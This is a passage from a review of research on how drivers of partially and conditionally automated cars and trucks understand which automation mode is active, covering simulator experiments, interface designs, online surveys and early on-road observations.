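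Their statistical model also separates the graphics' effect through awareness from any other effect they had. For the planned path, the two estimates are 0.33 and −0.34, which nearly cancel out. For the boxes, they are 0.43 and 0.01, which is more encouraging, but the interval for the second estimate runs from −0.68 to 0.70. The boxes may well have helped drivers take over, but 12 drivers in each group are too few to establish this.

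Showing the operator what the automation perceives is the best answer so far to undetected failures, because it doesn't depend on the automation detecting its own errors. But the operator has to look at both the display and the road and compare them. It is reasonable to expect this of a safety driver or a Level 2 driver, but not of a Level 3 driver who is reading.

### Where drivers look

Monsaingeon and colleagues measured how drivers' gaze changed when a display showed the automation's limits. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 each had three sessions in a car simulator over three weeks. The simulated car had Level 2 automation that sometimes disengaged in sharp bends, fog and traffic jams, or where lane markings were worn away.

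One group had a basic visual display of which systems were on. The other also had a cloud-shaped indicator that grew and turned yellow, then red, as the automation approached a limit, with a message giving the reason. This group's steering wheel was stiffer while the automation was steering, and when automatic steering dropped out, they heard descending notes and felt the wheel vibrate.

The table shows the main differences between the groups. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group means, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

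| Measure | Limits display | Basic display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on instrument cluster before drop-out in a bend | 10% | 2% | *d* = 0.76 |
| Gaze on instrument cluster before drop-out at worn markings | 13% | 5% | *d* = 0.59 |
| Knowing that the automation can't handle every bend (0 to 10) | 6.2 | 4.3 | *d* = 0.60 |
| Knowing that cruise control can't always brake enough (0 to 10) | 3.8 | 2.0 | *d* = 0.57 |
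| Average distance from lane centre after drop-out in fog | 0.29 m | 0.43 m | *d* = 0.65 |
| Workload (0 to 60) | 21.6 | 16.2 | *d* = 0.74 |
| Median change in trust, first to last session | +1 | 0 | *r* = 0.42 |

The limits display clearly drew drivers' eyes to the instrument cluster. The percentages for bends are uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 42% to 50% with the limits display and 8% to 9% without, but in both sets the percentage is about five times as high with the display. Monsaingeon and colleagues regard these glances as appropriate attention to the state of the automation, but drivers who look at the cluster just before a sharp bend are not looking at the bend.

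Drivers gained little in return. They kept their lane significantly better only in fog, and they kept no more distance in traffic jams. In fog they looked at the cluster no more than the other group did, so the benefit probably came from something they could notice without looking directly at it. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers saw the cloud in their peripheral vision. The notes or the vibration could explain the benefit equally well, since the experiment changed all of them at once.

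The display also did little to prevent mode confusion. The automation dropped out only partially in sharp bends, as cruise control stayed on. When asked whether cruise control was suspended in sharp bends, drivers with the limits display scored 4.1 out of 10 after the first session and 5.1 after the last, while those with the basic display scored 5.9 and 6.0. The difference was not significant, but the scores provide no evidence that three sessions with the limits display had taught drivers which part of the automation they would lose.

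Another way to deal with distraction is to interrupt whatever the driver is doing. Gerber and colleagues (2024) had drivers watch videos on a head-up display in a simulated Level 3 car and compared three ways of signalling uncertainty. Seeing Machines' *Evaluating Head-Up Display Designs for Conditional Automated Driving* summarises the results. (Seeing Machines makes driver-monitoring systems, and its staff took part in the research.)

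In the first version, a bar beside the video showed how uncertain the automation was. Drivers seemed distracted by the bar and did not check the road in response. In the second, the video paused whenever the automation was uncertain, and drivers began dividing their attention between the video and the road. A third version combined the bar with the pauses and improved monitoring the most, perhaps because drivers learned that a change in the bar meant a pause was coming. The pauses had no significant effect on what drivers remembered of the video.

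This approach gets drivers to look up, but they may not take control any sooner. In Gaspar's experiment, the quiz screen went black 0.3 seconds before three of the six takeover requests. Drivers looked up faster then (*p* = 0.0003) but took longer to take over (*p* = 0.003). The approach also works only when the vehicle controls the screen. A truck could pause a film on its own display, but it would need some extra connection to interrupt the driver's phone, and it could not interrupt a driver using a paper logbook this way.

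Wersing, of the Honda Research Institute Europe, and colleagues designed a non-visual display that uses vibration to convey where and when something nearby needs attention, and how uncertain the system is about its location. In a driving simulator, they found signs that people performed better with a version that passed on uncertain information than with a more conservative one.

Drivers can also rely on a display so much that they stop watching for hazards themselves. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* (He, Kanaan and Donmez) tested 48 car drivers, half of them novices, in a fixed-base simulator with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The drivers could do a word-search task on a touchscreen whenever they chose. Sixteen had a display that showed only whether the automation was on. Another 16 also had takeover requests and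 information about what the automation could handle. The remaining 16 had all of these and information about surrounding traffic.

He and colleagues studied whether drivers would anticipate events, for instance by preparing to brake when a vehicle merged in front of the one they were following. Drivers given takeover requests and capability information anticipated events less than those with the basic display, and paid less attention to clues on the road. Drivers also given information about surrounding traffic anticipated events more than either of the other groups.

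When drivers had to intervene, those with traffic information kept the safest gaps. Drivers with only takeover requests and capability information kept safer gaps than those with the basic display, despite having anticipated less. The takeover requests probably made up for their inattention. In a silent failure, they would have had no request to rely on and would have been less likely to anticipate the danger.

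The results favour displays that direct the operator's attention to the traffic as well as the automation. But a vehicle's own sensors can supply only part of the information that He and colleagues displayed. The rest would have to come by radio from other vehicles and the road network, so a truck could show it only where they were equipped to send it.

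## Experiments on lights, sounds and other signals of the active mode

A driver may know that the automation is working well but not whether they have to supervise it. Some displays address this by showing which mode is on or what the driver must do. Researchers have tried coloured light, plain words, speech, vibrating seats and a car that tilts, and have tested nearly all of these on ordinary motorists in cars or car simulators.

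### The automation's state or the driver's task

Rössger et al. describe the driver's basic question as "Who is doing what at the moment". A display can answer by showing the state of the automation, for example with an icon for lane centring, which leaves the driver to work out that they must keep watching the road. It can also show the driver's task, for example with the words "watch the road", without showing what the automation is doing.

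A driver who sees that the automation is on and working well may wrongly conclude that nobody needs to watch the road. A display that shows the driver's task avoids that mistake, but "watch the road" is correct in every mode up to Level 2, so the driver can't tell from it which mode is active. In the invented truck with one icon for two states, a driver could obey the instruction and still wrongly believe that the truck was steering.

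*Human machine interface design for continuous support of mode awareness* (Tinga, Cleij and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, compared the two approaches online. Participants watched simulated drives while an experimenter guided them over Microsoft Teams. The display showed either how reliable the automation was or what the driver had to do and which other activities were allowed. Some versions also helped the driver anticipate the next change of mode by showing how much time was left, which mode came next and why. Participants thought aloud during the drives and then reported their experience and preferences.

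The reliability display was easier to understand and use, especially when it included information about upcoming changes. That information helped people understand what was about to happen, and Tinga and colleagues found no sign that it overloaded them or made them rely too much on the automation. But people who saw the task display had a clearer idea of which activities were allowed, according to Czupi and Shi's (2025) summary of the experiment in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*.

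That may be the more important kind of understanding for someone supervising a truck, since the dangerous mistake is to pick up a phone at the wrong level. The two displays also differed in both what they told people and how they were drawn. The reliability display used emoticons and the task display used pictures of activities, so people may simply have found the faces easier to read. Everyone saw one display or the other, so the experiment can't show how much either helps compared with having neither.

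Czupi and Shi, of Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, tested a display that stated the driver's role in words. Their 37 participants worked at the institute, but outside its automotive engineering division. They all first read a general explanation of the roles a person can have in an automated vehicle. They then watched short videos of an instrument cluster as each of seven systems switched on, from adaptive cruise control to remote driving.

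Nineteen people saw descriptive system names, such as "Assisted Mode", followed for most systems by a reminder, such as "Please supervise and correct". The other 18 saw the same icons and colours with names in the style of car marketing, such as "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Question | Descriptive names and reminders | Marketing names, no reminders |
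|---|---|---|
| What is your role? | 73% | 50% |
| Who is doing the driving? | 68% | 53% |
| How may you behave? | 68% | 51% |
| Which of six activities are allowed? | 53% | 44% |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last is not. The advantage was especially clear for hands-off Level 2 driving, where people can easily assume that having their hands free means they are no longer responsible for driving. The names alone seem to have confused people badly. Nobody in the marketing group could put the seven names in order of automation, while six of the 19 people in the other group could.

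The participants only had to watch the cluster and answer questions, and the reminders nearly gave them the answers. More than half of those who saw the reminders said they had relied on them. The result shows that plain words are easier to understand than brand names, but not that a driver would remember the words an hour later. Czupi and Shi changed the names and added the reminders at the same time, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

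### An interface built around coloured light

Icons and text work only when the operator looks at them. MEDIATOR, an EU research project that SWOV coordinated, tried to avoid this limitation by colouring much of the vehicle's interior according to the mode. *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness* (Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues, 2023) describes the design, which is for a car with automation up to Level 4.

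| Name shown to the driver | SAE level | Driver's duty | Colour | Lit part of the bar in the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 0 | Drive | White | None |
| Assisted driving | 1 and 2 | Supervise throughout | Amber | Half |
| Piloted driving | 3 | Be ready to take over | Purple | Half |
| Piloted driving | 4 | None | Dimmed purple | All |

The ambient light comes from below the dashboard and from the sides of the doors. The gear shifter and parts of the screens take the same colour. Van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues (2023) write in *Guidelines safe HMI design* that the eye is very sensitive to amber, which suits a mode that needs the driver's attention, and less sensitive to purple. They avoided red and green because drivers already attach meanings to them, and blue because it made people in the car look pale.

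A bar of LEDs in the steering wheel shows how soon the mode will change. As a change approaches, the bar shrinks towards its middle, its ends pulse and a gentle sound plays. A timer in the instrument cluster counts down in step with the bar. An icon beside the timer shows the mode, and two smaller icons stand for adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane keeping (LKA).

When a new mode begins, a voice names it and the same words appear on a head-up display. The icons, the bar and the ambient light then come on one after another to show the driver that they belong together. The sequence takes 20 seconds, which may be too slow for a mode that ends early, as the Level 3 feature did for the TNO test team near Düsseldorf when traffic sped up within seconds of its activation.

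The interface also shows the driver's task indirectly. Email and social media icons are grey in the manual and assisted modes and become available in piloted driving. At Level 4 the steering wheel moves away from the driver.

The team began with a literature review and five small studies with a total of 146 participants, and spent about a year on the first full design. It then used a method from software development called rapid iterative testing and evaluation, in which a few people try a design, the team fixes the problems it saw, and a few more people try the new version. The team ran six rounds with three people each. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and thought aloud while they saw each of the four modes for three minutes. The team did not explain what anything meant.

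Several of the features above come from these rounds. The first version had a second LED bar on the dashboard, which confused people, so the team removed it. People missed the shrinking bar, so the team added the pulse and the sound. The ACC and LKA icons originally went dark at Levels 3 and 4, even though the automation was doing more, which baffled participants. In the final version, the icons stay lit with a plus sign beside them.

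| Measure | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the team identified | 13 | 6 |
| Comprehension, as the team rated it (1 to 10) | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Help in understanding, as participants rated it (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 67 | 78 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 17 | 18 |

The large rise in comprehension may partly reflect bias in the ratings. The three raters, who included the lead designer and another designer, had all worked on the interface for a long time. They knew which version each participant was seeing and presumably hoped to see an improvement. The participants' own ratings of how well the interface helped them understand hardly changed. Their usability scores rose by about 12 points, but with three people in a round, the standard error of that difference is about 11 points. Tinga and colleagues sensibly did not test any of these changes for significance.

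Testing in rounds is a good way to find faults, and the team found and corrected many. The tests can't show that coloured light works better than an ordinary icon, because participants saw no other interface. Participants also saw each mode separately, with a break in between, so the tests could not show whether drivers would notice a change of mode.

The colours also do not clearly show two distinctions. Amber covers both Level 1 and Level 2, so if lane centring switches off and cruise control stays on, the cab stays amber. Only the small ACC and LKA icons could show the difference, and some participants did not know what those abbreviations meant. The ambient light is purple at both Level 3 and Level 4 and differs only in brightness, although a driver may sleep at Level 4 but not at Level 3. Tinga and colleagues gave both levels the same name to limit the number of labels, and because the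 car would move up to Level 4 by itself when it could. The team reports that participants understood the difference in duties, but those participants had just seen the modes within a few minutes of each other. A driver waking in a purple cab would have no other shade to compare it with.

MEDIATOR then moved the interface into driving simulators and test cars. In one road trial, some of the lights were too dim to see, although they had been more than bright enough in the laboratory. Van Grondelle and colleagues treated this as a fault of the prototype and corrected it before the next trial. Lights in a truck cab with a large windscreen might also be too dim on a sunny day. The team also dropped the white light, so the cab now goes dark when the driver has to drive manually. This change is questionable because the pilots Sarter and Woods studied were poor at noticing when a symbol disappeared.

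One of the project's experiments compared interfaces with and without lights. Muthumani and Wang (2022), whose results van Grondelle and colleagues report, tested 24 people in a driving simulator while they played a game on a touchscreen. The basic interface used icons, sounds, speech and a vibrating seat belt to signal changes between assisted and piloted driving. A second version added 33 LEDs in the steering wheel, and a third added 20 on the windscreen. Before a planned change, the LEDs went out one by one to the sound of a ticking clock. In an emergency, they pulsed red.

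Two-thirds of the participants liked the steering-wheel lights best. That version also had the highest scores for usability and desirability, but the differences were not significant. These results are all opinions and do not show whether the lights helped anyone understand the mode.

### Getting through to a driver who is looking elsewhere

*Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016), a University of Twente study, tested three interfaces and measured more than drivers' opinions. Thirty-seven drivers aged 20 to 64 used each interface in a fixed-base car simulator with a Level 2 traffic jam assistant, which worked up to 50 km/h as long as it could detect lane lines and a vehicle to follow. A tablet on the centre console offered news and music, and the researchers encouraged drivers to use it whenever they judged that the traffic allowed.

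The first used only sound, with a beep to get the driver's attention and a loud rattle to signal that the driver had to take over. The second added an icon behind the steering wheel that showed the state of the automation and the reason for a warning. The third replaced the icon with light. The steering wheel glowed blue while the automation was working, and the edge of the windscreen or a side window lit up yellow in the direction of a possible hazard. Red light signalled that the driver had to take over, and came with two pulses of vibration at the front of the seat, intended to prompt the driver to brake.

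| Measure | Sound only | Sound and icon | Sound, light and vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a silent warning where two roads merged | Not tested | 9 of 22 (41%) | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Collided when they had to intervene | 7 of 48 (15%) | 6 of 47 (13%) | 10 of 49 (20%) |
| Took over after the vehicle ahead left the lane | 9 of 23 (39%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Average time to take over in that event | 4.3 s | 4.9 s | 5.3 s |
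| Preferred this interface | 6 of 34 | 9 of 34 | 19 of 34 |

The clearest result is in the first row (*p* = 0.004). The interface gave that warning without sound or vibration, so the improvement came from the light alone. A driver reading a tablet can notice a yellow glow at the edge of the windscreen but has to look up to see an icon behind the wheel.

None of the differences in collisions or takeovers was significant. Van den Beukel and colleagues suggest that the combination of rattle, red light and vibration startled people, which might explain why they collided most often when it was used. Twenty-one participants did find something unpleasant about how it attracted attention, and five reported a fright. However, the gap in collisions between 15% and 20% is small enough to be chance.

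The third row comes closest to testing mode awareness. When the vehicle ahead changed lanes, the automation had nothing to follow and switched itself off, and the car signalled the driver to take over. Across all three interfaces, drivers took over in only half of the 68 cases. They knew about this limit from the instructions but had not practised responding to it. In another event, traffic hovered around 50 km/h and the car warned that the automation might stop. When the researchers paused the simulation and asked the reason for the warning, 39% of drivers with the light understood it, compared with 16% of those with the icon. The difference narrowly missed significance even on a one-sided test, but it is surprising because, of the two, only the icon could show the reason.

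The experiment had a sound-only baseline but no condition without any signals. It also did not test whether drivers noticed the blue light on the wheel, although that was the part of the interface that showed the mode.

How well a light works depends on where the driver is looking. A driver using a tablet on the centre console can still see the windscreen at the edge of their vision, but one reaching behind the seat cannot. Both can hear a sound, and both can feel a vibration in the seat as long as they are sitting in it. But a chime or pulse is brief, and a driver who misses or misunderstands it cannot check it again, whereas a light stays on for as long as the mode does. A mode signal therefore probably needs a sound or vibration to mark the change and a light to show the mode afterwards.

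The timing of the two also matters. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (2023) describes a simulator experiment that compared two takeover warnings. The 54 drivers, aged 18 to 40, sat in a complete Ford Fusion surrounded by screens and went through one event at each level of automation from 0 to 3. At Level 3 they were watching a video on a tablet.

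In the staged design, the words "Takeover control" appeared in the instrument cluster, and a beep followed about five seconds later. In the simultaneous design, text, a pictogram and a voice indicated the required action at the same time, for instance pressing the brake to switch off adaptive cruise control.

Drivers with the simultaneous warning took over slightly sooner at every level, but the differences were not significant. They looked away from the road less often and at the instrument cluster less often, though only the Level 3 results were significant. After the Level 1 event they also changed speed more smoothly. Trust and usability ratings did not differ.

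The simultaneous warning probably did better at Level 3 because a driver watching a video is unlikely to notice silent text. But that warning also used speech instead of a beep and gave a specific instruction, so the comparison can't show which of these changes helped. Every driver received one of the two warnings, so the comparison also can't show how much better either was than no warning.

### Announcing what the car is about to do

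Sound can also keep a driver informed between takeovers. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, ran simulator experiments on Level 2 and Level 3 driving that varied what information drivers received and how they received it. Drivers trusted and accepted the automation more when it gave them information during the drive, and announcing its manoeuvres by sound was particularly effective. The sounds included beeps and spatial sound, which seems to come from a particular direction.

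These results concern trust and acceptance, so they do not show that drivers knew the mode any better. A sound before each lane change would at least remind a driver that the automation was steering. If lane centring had dropped out, though, the driver would hear nothing, which is easy to miss. In a truck that changes lanes once an hour, the driver could learn almost nothing from that silence.

Kim also criticises how other researchers use sound. A beep attracts attention but irritates drivers, so Kim offers a design idea: replacing the beep in takeover requests with ambient sound that guides the driver back to the task. This may suit truck drivers, who would hear the same signal for years, but it would have to stand out from engine and tyre noise without becoming another alarm.

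A car can also signal a manoeuvre by moving its body. *Multimodal Feedback for Passengers of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Wald, 2024) reports three motorway studies of this, with 143 participants in total, from a joint project between the Technical University of Munich and Audi. The test car's suspension could tilt the body forwards and backwards (pitch) or from side to side (roll) to show what the automation was about to do. A driver feels such movements through the sense of balance, wherever they are looking and whatever they are listening to.

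The first study looked at the levels of automation separately, the second at changes between them, and the third at mode awareness. Wald combined the movements with lights and sounds, so the studies show what motion can add to other signals but not how well it works alone.

Pitch and roll helped drivers at Level 2 and made supervising less demanding. At a higher level, drivers were busy with something else and found the same movements distracting. People who learned what the movements meant before feeling them rated them as less meaningful, but still found the car more predictable with them. Wald concludes that a car should use motion to signal what it will do next at Level 2 and keep all signals to a minimum at higher levels.

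This fits the driver's needs at each level. A supervisor benefits from knowing about a lane change in advance because they may have to stop it, while a Level 3 driver only needs to know when to take over. The difference might also help drivers tell the levels apart, because they could feel whether the car leaned before each manoeuvre.

Trucks would need a different method, because tilting a loaded trailer to signal the driver would be unwise. Many highway tractors have a separately sprung cab, and a maker could perhaps move that or the seat instead. The signal would have to feel different from the pitching and swaying that a truck driver feels all day.

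### Switching between Level 2 and Level 3

Wald's second study dealt with changes between automation levels because researchers expect the most confusion there. Wald et al. (2022) warn that drivers of a vehicle with several levels may be unsure which one is active. The greatest concern is a drop from Level 3 to Level 2, because the driver has been ignoring the road, as Level 3 allows, and has to start watching it again while the car steers as before.

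Feldhütter, Segler and Bengler (2018), in *Does Shifting Between Conditionally and Partially Automated Driving Lead to a Loss*, found that drivers were less aware of the mode when the car had additional automation functions. An interface that adapted to the situation made no detectable difference.

The finding depends on how researchers measure mode awareness. Kurpiers and colleagues give an example from Feldhütter's work, in which drivers watched the road less after a period at Level 3. This could reflect either confusion or too much trust.

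A later simulator experiment with 45 drivers examined this more closely. It included a short stretch of manual driving between Level 3 and Level 2, which might break the habit of looking away. Gaze measurements and interviews both suggested that drivers watched the road less because they relied too much on Level 2, which had proved so reliable, not because they had lost track of the mode.

If that is right, a better mode signal would not have made those drivers more attentive. The remedy would have to change their opinion of the automation or detect that they had stopped watching.

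The result comes from short drives in which one level of automation closely followed another. American truck drivers are more likely to switch levels between shifts, because conditional automation in the United States is still mainly confined to simulators and trials. A safety driver might spend one week in a prototype that does all the driving and the next in a Level 2 tractor with a different manufacturer's lights, with no signal in either cab that the level has changed.

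## Surveys of how drivers read displays and icons

A driver who changes vehicles has to work out what the new vehicle can do from unfamiliar icons and words. A simulator experiment can test this on a few dozen people, and an online survey on hundreds or thousands. Survey respondents look at a picture or read about a situation, then answer questions about who is driving. The surveys described here all concern cars, and none reports separate results for truck drivers.

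### Knowing which functions the vehicle has

Some drivers do not know what automation their car has. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 1,487 American car owners whether their car had adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. The survey covered only models from 2021 onwards that a Consumer Reports catalogue listed as having both features as standard, so the right answer was always yes.

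About 17% of owners said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29% said it had no lane keeping. Yet about 78% were very or fully confident of their answer about lane keeping, compared with 73% for cruise control. The share who knew they had lane keeping rose from about 61% for 2021 models to over 90% for 2025 models.

Owners who were right and confident most often said it was because they had used the function, and many mentioned a dealer's explanation or clear feedback from the car. Those who were wrong and unsure tended to say they had never tried it or had received no information. This doesn't prove that a dealer's explanation helps, since buyers who are keen on the technology may also ask the dealer more questions.

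Because the right answer was always yes, the survey could not detect the more dangerous mistake, which is believing that a car has a function it lacks. The catalogue describes models rather than individual cars, so a few of the "wrong" owners may have been right. A truck driver who often changes tractors could easily overlook a function the tractor has or assume one it lacks.

### The steering wheel with and without hands

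Lane keeping may be harder to recognise partly because the name covers both lane centring, which steers continuously, and lane departure prevention, which leaves the steering to the driver and intervenes only when the vehicle is about to cross a line. Manufacturers have also swapped the symbols. Perrier, Louw and colleagues (2019) found that Nissan used the lane-keeping symbol for a departure warning, while Toyota used the departure-warning symbol for lane centring.

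Perrier, Louw and Carsten (2021), in *User-centred design evaluation of symbols for adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, tested four symbols for lane centring in an online survey of 328 drivers. All four showed a steering wheel between lane lines, two of them with hands on the wheel. Each driver saw one symbol, as if on a button in a car, and described what the function would do. Drivers described the function more accurately when the symbol had no hands. Some of those who saw hands thought the symbol was a takeover request or meant they were driving manually.

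In a second task, drivers matched seven symbols to descriptions of seven functions. A technical error left only 96 usable responses. Drivers matched symbols that showed no hands to lane centring 62% of the time, compared with 38.5% for symbols that showed hands. They matched the symbols that showed hands to lane departure prevention more often than to lane centring.

The symbol without hands therefore seems better, but Perrier and colleagues scored only whether drivers understood what the function does, not whether they knew that many lane-centring systems require hands on the wheel. A driver who sees a steering wheel without hands may understand that the car is steering but wrongly conclude that they can let go. For this reason, Perrier and colleagues recommend showing hands if the driver has to keep them on the wheel, even though their results suggest that more drivers would then misunderstand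 the function.

A symbol that drivers mistake for departure prevention may still be the safer choice for lane centring, because drivers who make that mistake will keep steering. In a truck that has both functions and similar symbols for them, a driver could also make the more dangerous mistake of taking departure prevention for lane centring, and might stop steering.

The survey also found that only 38% of drivers accurately described an adaptive cruise control symbol based on the international standard. About as many took it for something simpler, such as ordinary cruise control or a speed limiter. When the symbol also showed the gap to the vehicle ahead, 61% described it accurately. Drivers who had used assistance systems were not significantly better at interpreting the symbols than drivers who knew less about such systems, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a benefit.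 Professional car and truck drivers could take part, but Perrier and colleagues do not report those drivers' answers separately.

### Forty-five versions of one instrument cluster

A designer can avoid asking one steering wheel to convey both messages by giving the instruction about hands its own place on the display. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding of driving control mode*, tested this along with other features of the cluster. They examined 23 displays from 20 car brands and reduced them to a few generic designs:

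- three for cruise control, which showed the gap to the vehicle ahead as blocks, as a continuous carpet, or not at all
- five for lane keeping, which showed lanes, a steering wheel, or both in green
- three for the driver's hands, with an icon of hands on a wheel and the words "Keep hands on steering wheel", the icon alone, or nothing

Combining these gave 45 images. The researchers showed one image to each of 1,080 people. All were under 50 and had used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and most were in the United Kingdom. The researchers analysed 1,025 of the responses.

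The instruction about hands improved people's understanding. When asked whether they had to keep their hands on the wheel most of the time, 94.4% of people who saw the icon and text correctly said yes, compared with 87.8% of those who saw the icon alone and 82.5% of those who saw neither. Compared with showing neither, showing both cut the share of wrong or unsure answers by about two-thirds. A rough check on these percentages suggests that the benefit of adding the text (*p* ≈ 0.002) is clearer than that of the icon alone (*p* ≈ 0.05).

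The 82.5% is hard to interpret because everyone had just read in the survey's introduction that "you still have to keep your hands on the steering wheel", so it partly measures how many people remembered and believed this. Drivers without such a briefing would probably have done worse. Every image also contained a small lane-keeping icon of a steering wheel without hands, which may have misled some people, but the survey never varied the icon, so its effect is unknown. The comparison between the three versions is still fair, since all the groups had the same briefing and icon. But the gain of 12 percentage points applies to people who had already been told the answer, and the gain for others could well be larger.

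The cruise-control and lane-keeping graphics made no significant difference to who people thought was driving. Both functions were on in every image, so the survey compared different ways of drawing the same state and could not test whether people can tell from a display that lane keeping has switched off. The result therefore doesn't show that drivers ignore such graphics.

People disagreed widely about who was in control, whichever image they saw. More than 30% said the car was fully controlling speed and distance, while over 8% said the driver was. About 16% said the car was fully controlling the steering, and over 18% said the driver was. Kim and colleagues (2025) attribute the disagreement to confusion about how the car and driver share the work. The wording of the question probably exaggerated the disagreement, because the three middle answers ("the car is partly performing", "both…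 jointly" and "I… am partly performing") mean nearly the same thing. Real systems also differ in how much they steer, so people may have been describing their own cars. Neither explanation accounts for the people who thought the driver was fully controlling the speed, since the introduction had said the car did this.

More people said that the driver was doing all the steering when the instruction about hands was shown with the icon and text. Kim and colleagues welcome this as a sign of engagement, and it is the safer mistake. But the instruction, though correct about the driver's duty, seems to have left some people with a less accurate idea of what the automation was doing.

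### What a still image can test

A still image on a home computer can show whether people understand a symbol when they look straight at it and have as much time as they want. This is a useful first test because a symbol that people misread at a desk will probably confuse them in a cab too. It is also a quick way to compare many designs, whereas testing 45 clusters in a simulator, with 24 people for each, would take months.

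A survey can't show whether a driver will look at a symbol, notice when it changes, or act on it. The words "Keep hands on steering wheel" are hard to miss in a twelve-question survey but may be much easier to overlook after a truck driver has seen them every day for a month. A still image also leaves out helpful clues, such as the feel of the wheel turning by itself, so a driver on the road might sometimes understand more than a survey respondent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the automation's state changes continually in real driving and that people may understand it differently there.

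### Videos, training and system names

Video can at least show a display changing. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's point of view in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class with Level 2 automation. Half saw a simple instrument cluster layout and half saw a more complex one. Half the participants also had a short introduction to the icons beforehand. After each video, participants answered questions about what the automation had been doing and why.

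The car had a separate steering indicator, like the one that removed the dangerous pair of states from the invented truck in the theory section. A steering-wheel icon was green while lane centring was steering and grey when road conditions made it inactive, and it sometimes flashed yellow briefly in between. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the study, reports in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) that most of the people without training still struggled to identify when lane centring was inactive.

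Training helped many people recognise that lane centring was inactive, though they often still couldn't explain why. It did not help with cruise control. Almost everyone could tell when the car had adjusted its speed or detected a vehicle ahead, but most, trained or not, had trouble understanding what was happening when a vehicle ahead was too far away for the system to detect. People recognised what cruise control was doing equally well with the simple and complex layouts.

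Participants therefore did well when the display showed that the automation was doing something, but badly when it showed that the automation was not. Recognizing when the automation is not acting matters more for safety, because the driver may have to steer or brake, and a grey icon is a weak signal of this. Drivers on the road might miss even more, since the participants were not driving and knew they would be questioned after each video. IIHS suggests making the visual signal more obvious or adding a sound.

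A system's name can also mislead drivers about what the system allows, even before they have seen any icon. IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them only the names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. The others included Cadillac's Super Cruise, the only one of the five that did not warn drivers when they let go.

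### What drivers expect after they intervene

Drivers also need to know what the automation will do after they brake, steer or accelerate. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 838 drivers, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, for *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* The drivers read short descriptions of actions, such as pressing the brake pedal while Level 2 automation was on, and said who would then control speed, distance and steering. The researchers compared the answers with the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands.

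| Driver's action at Level 2 | Task | Drivers who expected to do it themselves | Brands whose automation stops doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | Speed | 87% | 9 of 9 |
| Presses the brake | Steering | 77% | 5 of 9 |
| Turns the wheel | Speed | 46% | 0 of 9 |
| Turns the wheel | Steering | 94% | 5 of 9 |
| Presses the accelerator | Speed | 86% | 5 of 9, after a long press |
| Presses the accelerator | Steering | 44% | 2 of 9, after a long press |

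Drivers were most clearly wrong about what happens after they turn the wheel. Almost half expected to control the speed themselves, but cruise control stays on in all nine brands. A driver who swerves around a piece of tyre may then find the vehicle speeding up again when they expected it to slow down.

Braking could lead to a more dangerous mistake. Almost a quarter of the drivers expected the car to keep steering after they braked, but it would do so in only four of the nine brands. A driver who has correctly learned how one car behaves may therefore be wrong about the next. Researchers have also seen drivers on real roads misjudge which functions remain on after a change of mode.

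The 13% who expected the car to control its speed after the driver braked were wrong for all nine brands. This mistake could matter more in a truck, because a driver who taps the brake on a long descent and expects cruise control to keep holding the speed could find a loaded trailer pushing the truck faster.

The survey's wording may have affected these results. Its introduction said that the driver's actions "may disengage" the automation and described it as "being turned off", which could have led people to expect more control. Only 229 of the 838 had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, so many were guessing. Those with experience may have answered correctly for their own cars, but the researchers did not check this. Still, fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so people were generally willing to commit to an answer.

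At Level 3, drivers expected the automation to keep control of more tasks. After braking, 48% thought the car would continue steering, compared with 23% at Level 2, and about a third would not keep their hands on the wheel. Takeover requests were much clearer. Fewer than 10% thought the car would keep control of any task after one.

Kim and colleagues (2024) also asked drivers how they would take over after such a request, and let them choose several methods. The most popular were putting their hands on the wheel (73%) and pressing the brake (55%). Only 4% chose the accelerator, the pedal that the TNO test driver near Düsseldorf pressed. People answering at home may picture a hazard that they have to brake for, even though a driver in moving traffic may need to speed up.

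## Observation of drivers on real roads

Researchers have observed drivers on public roads by riding with them or by recording them for weeks with cameras in their cars. These studies show what drivers actually do, whereas survey respondents can only imagine what they would do in traffic. Nearly all of the drivers observed were ordinary motorists.

### Early studies of Level 2 cars

In 2017 Mica Endsley, an expert on how operators keep track of a situation, published a record of her six months with a Tesla Model S. She described mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. One person's experience cannot show how common these problems are, but Banks, Eriksson and colleagues (2018), in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, take her experience as a sign that even experienced and expert drivers can have them. They suggest that software updates contribute to the problems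 by repeatedly changing how the car behaves.

Banks and colleagues observed 12 drivers aged 20 to 49 in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's name for its Level 2 automation. Each drove for about 40 minutes on roads and motorways in Warwickshire, England, with a supervisor in the passenger seat. All had used driver assistance before, but four were wrong about the mode at some point, one of them twice. In all five cases the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off, which is more dangerous than the reverse.

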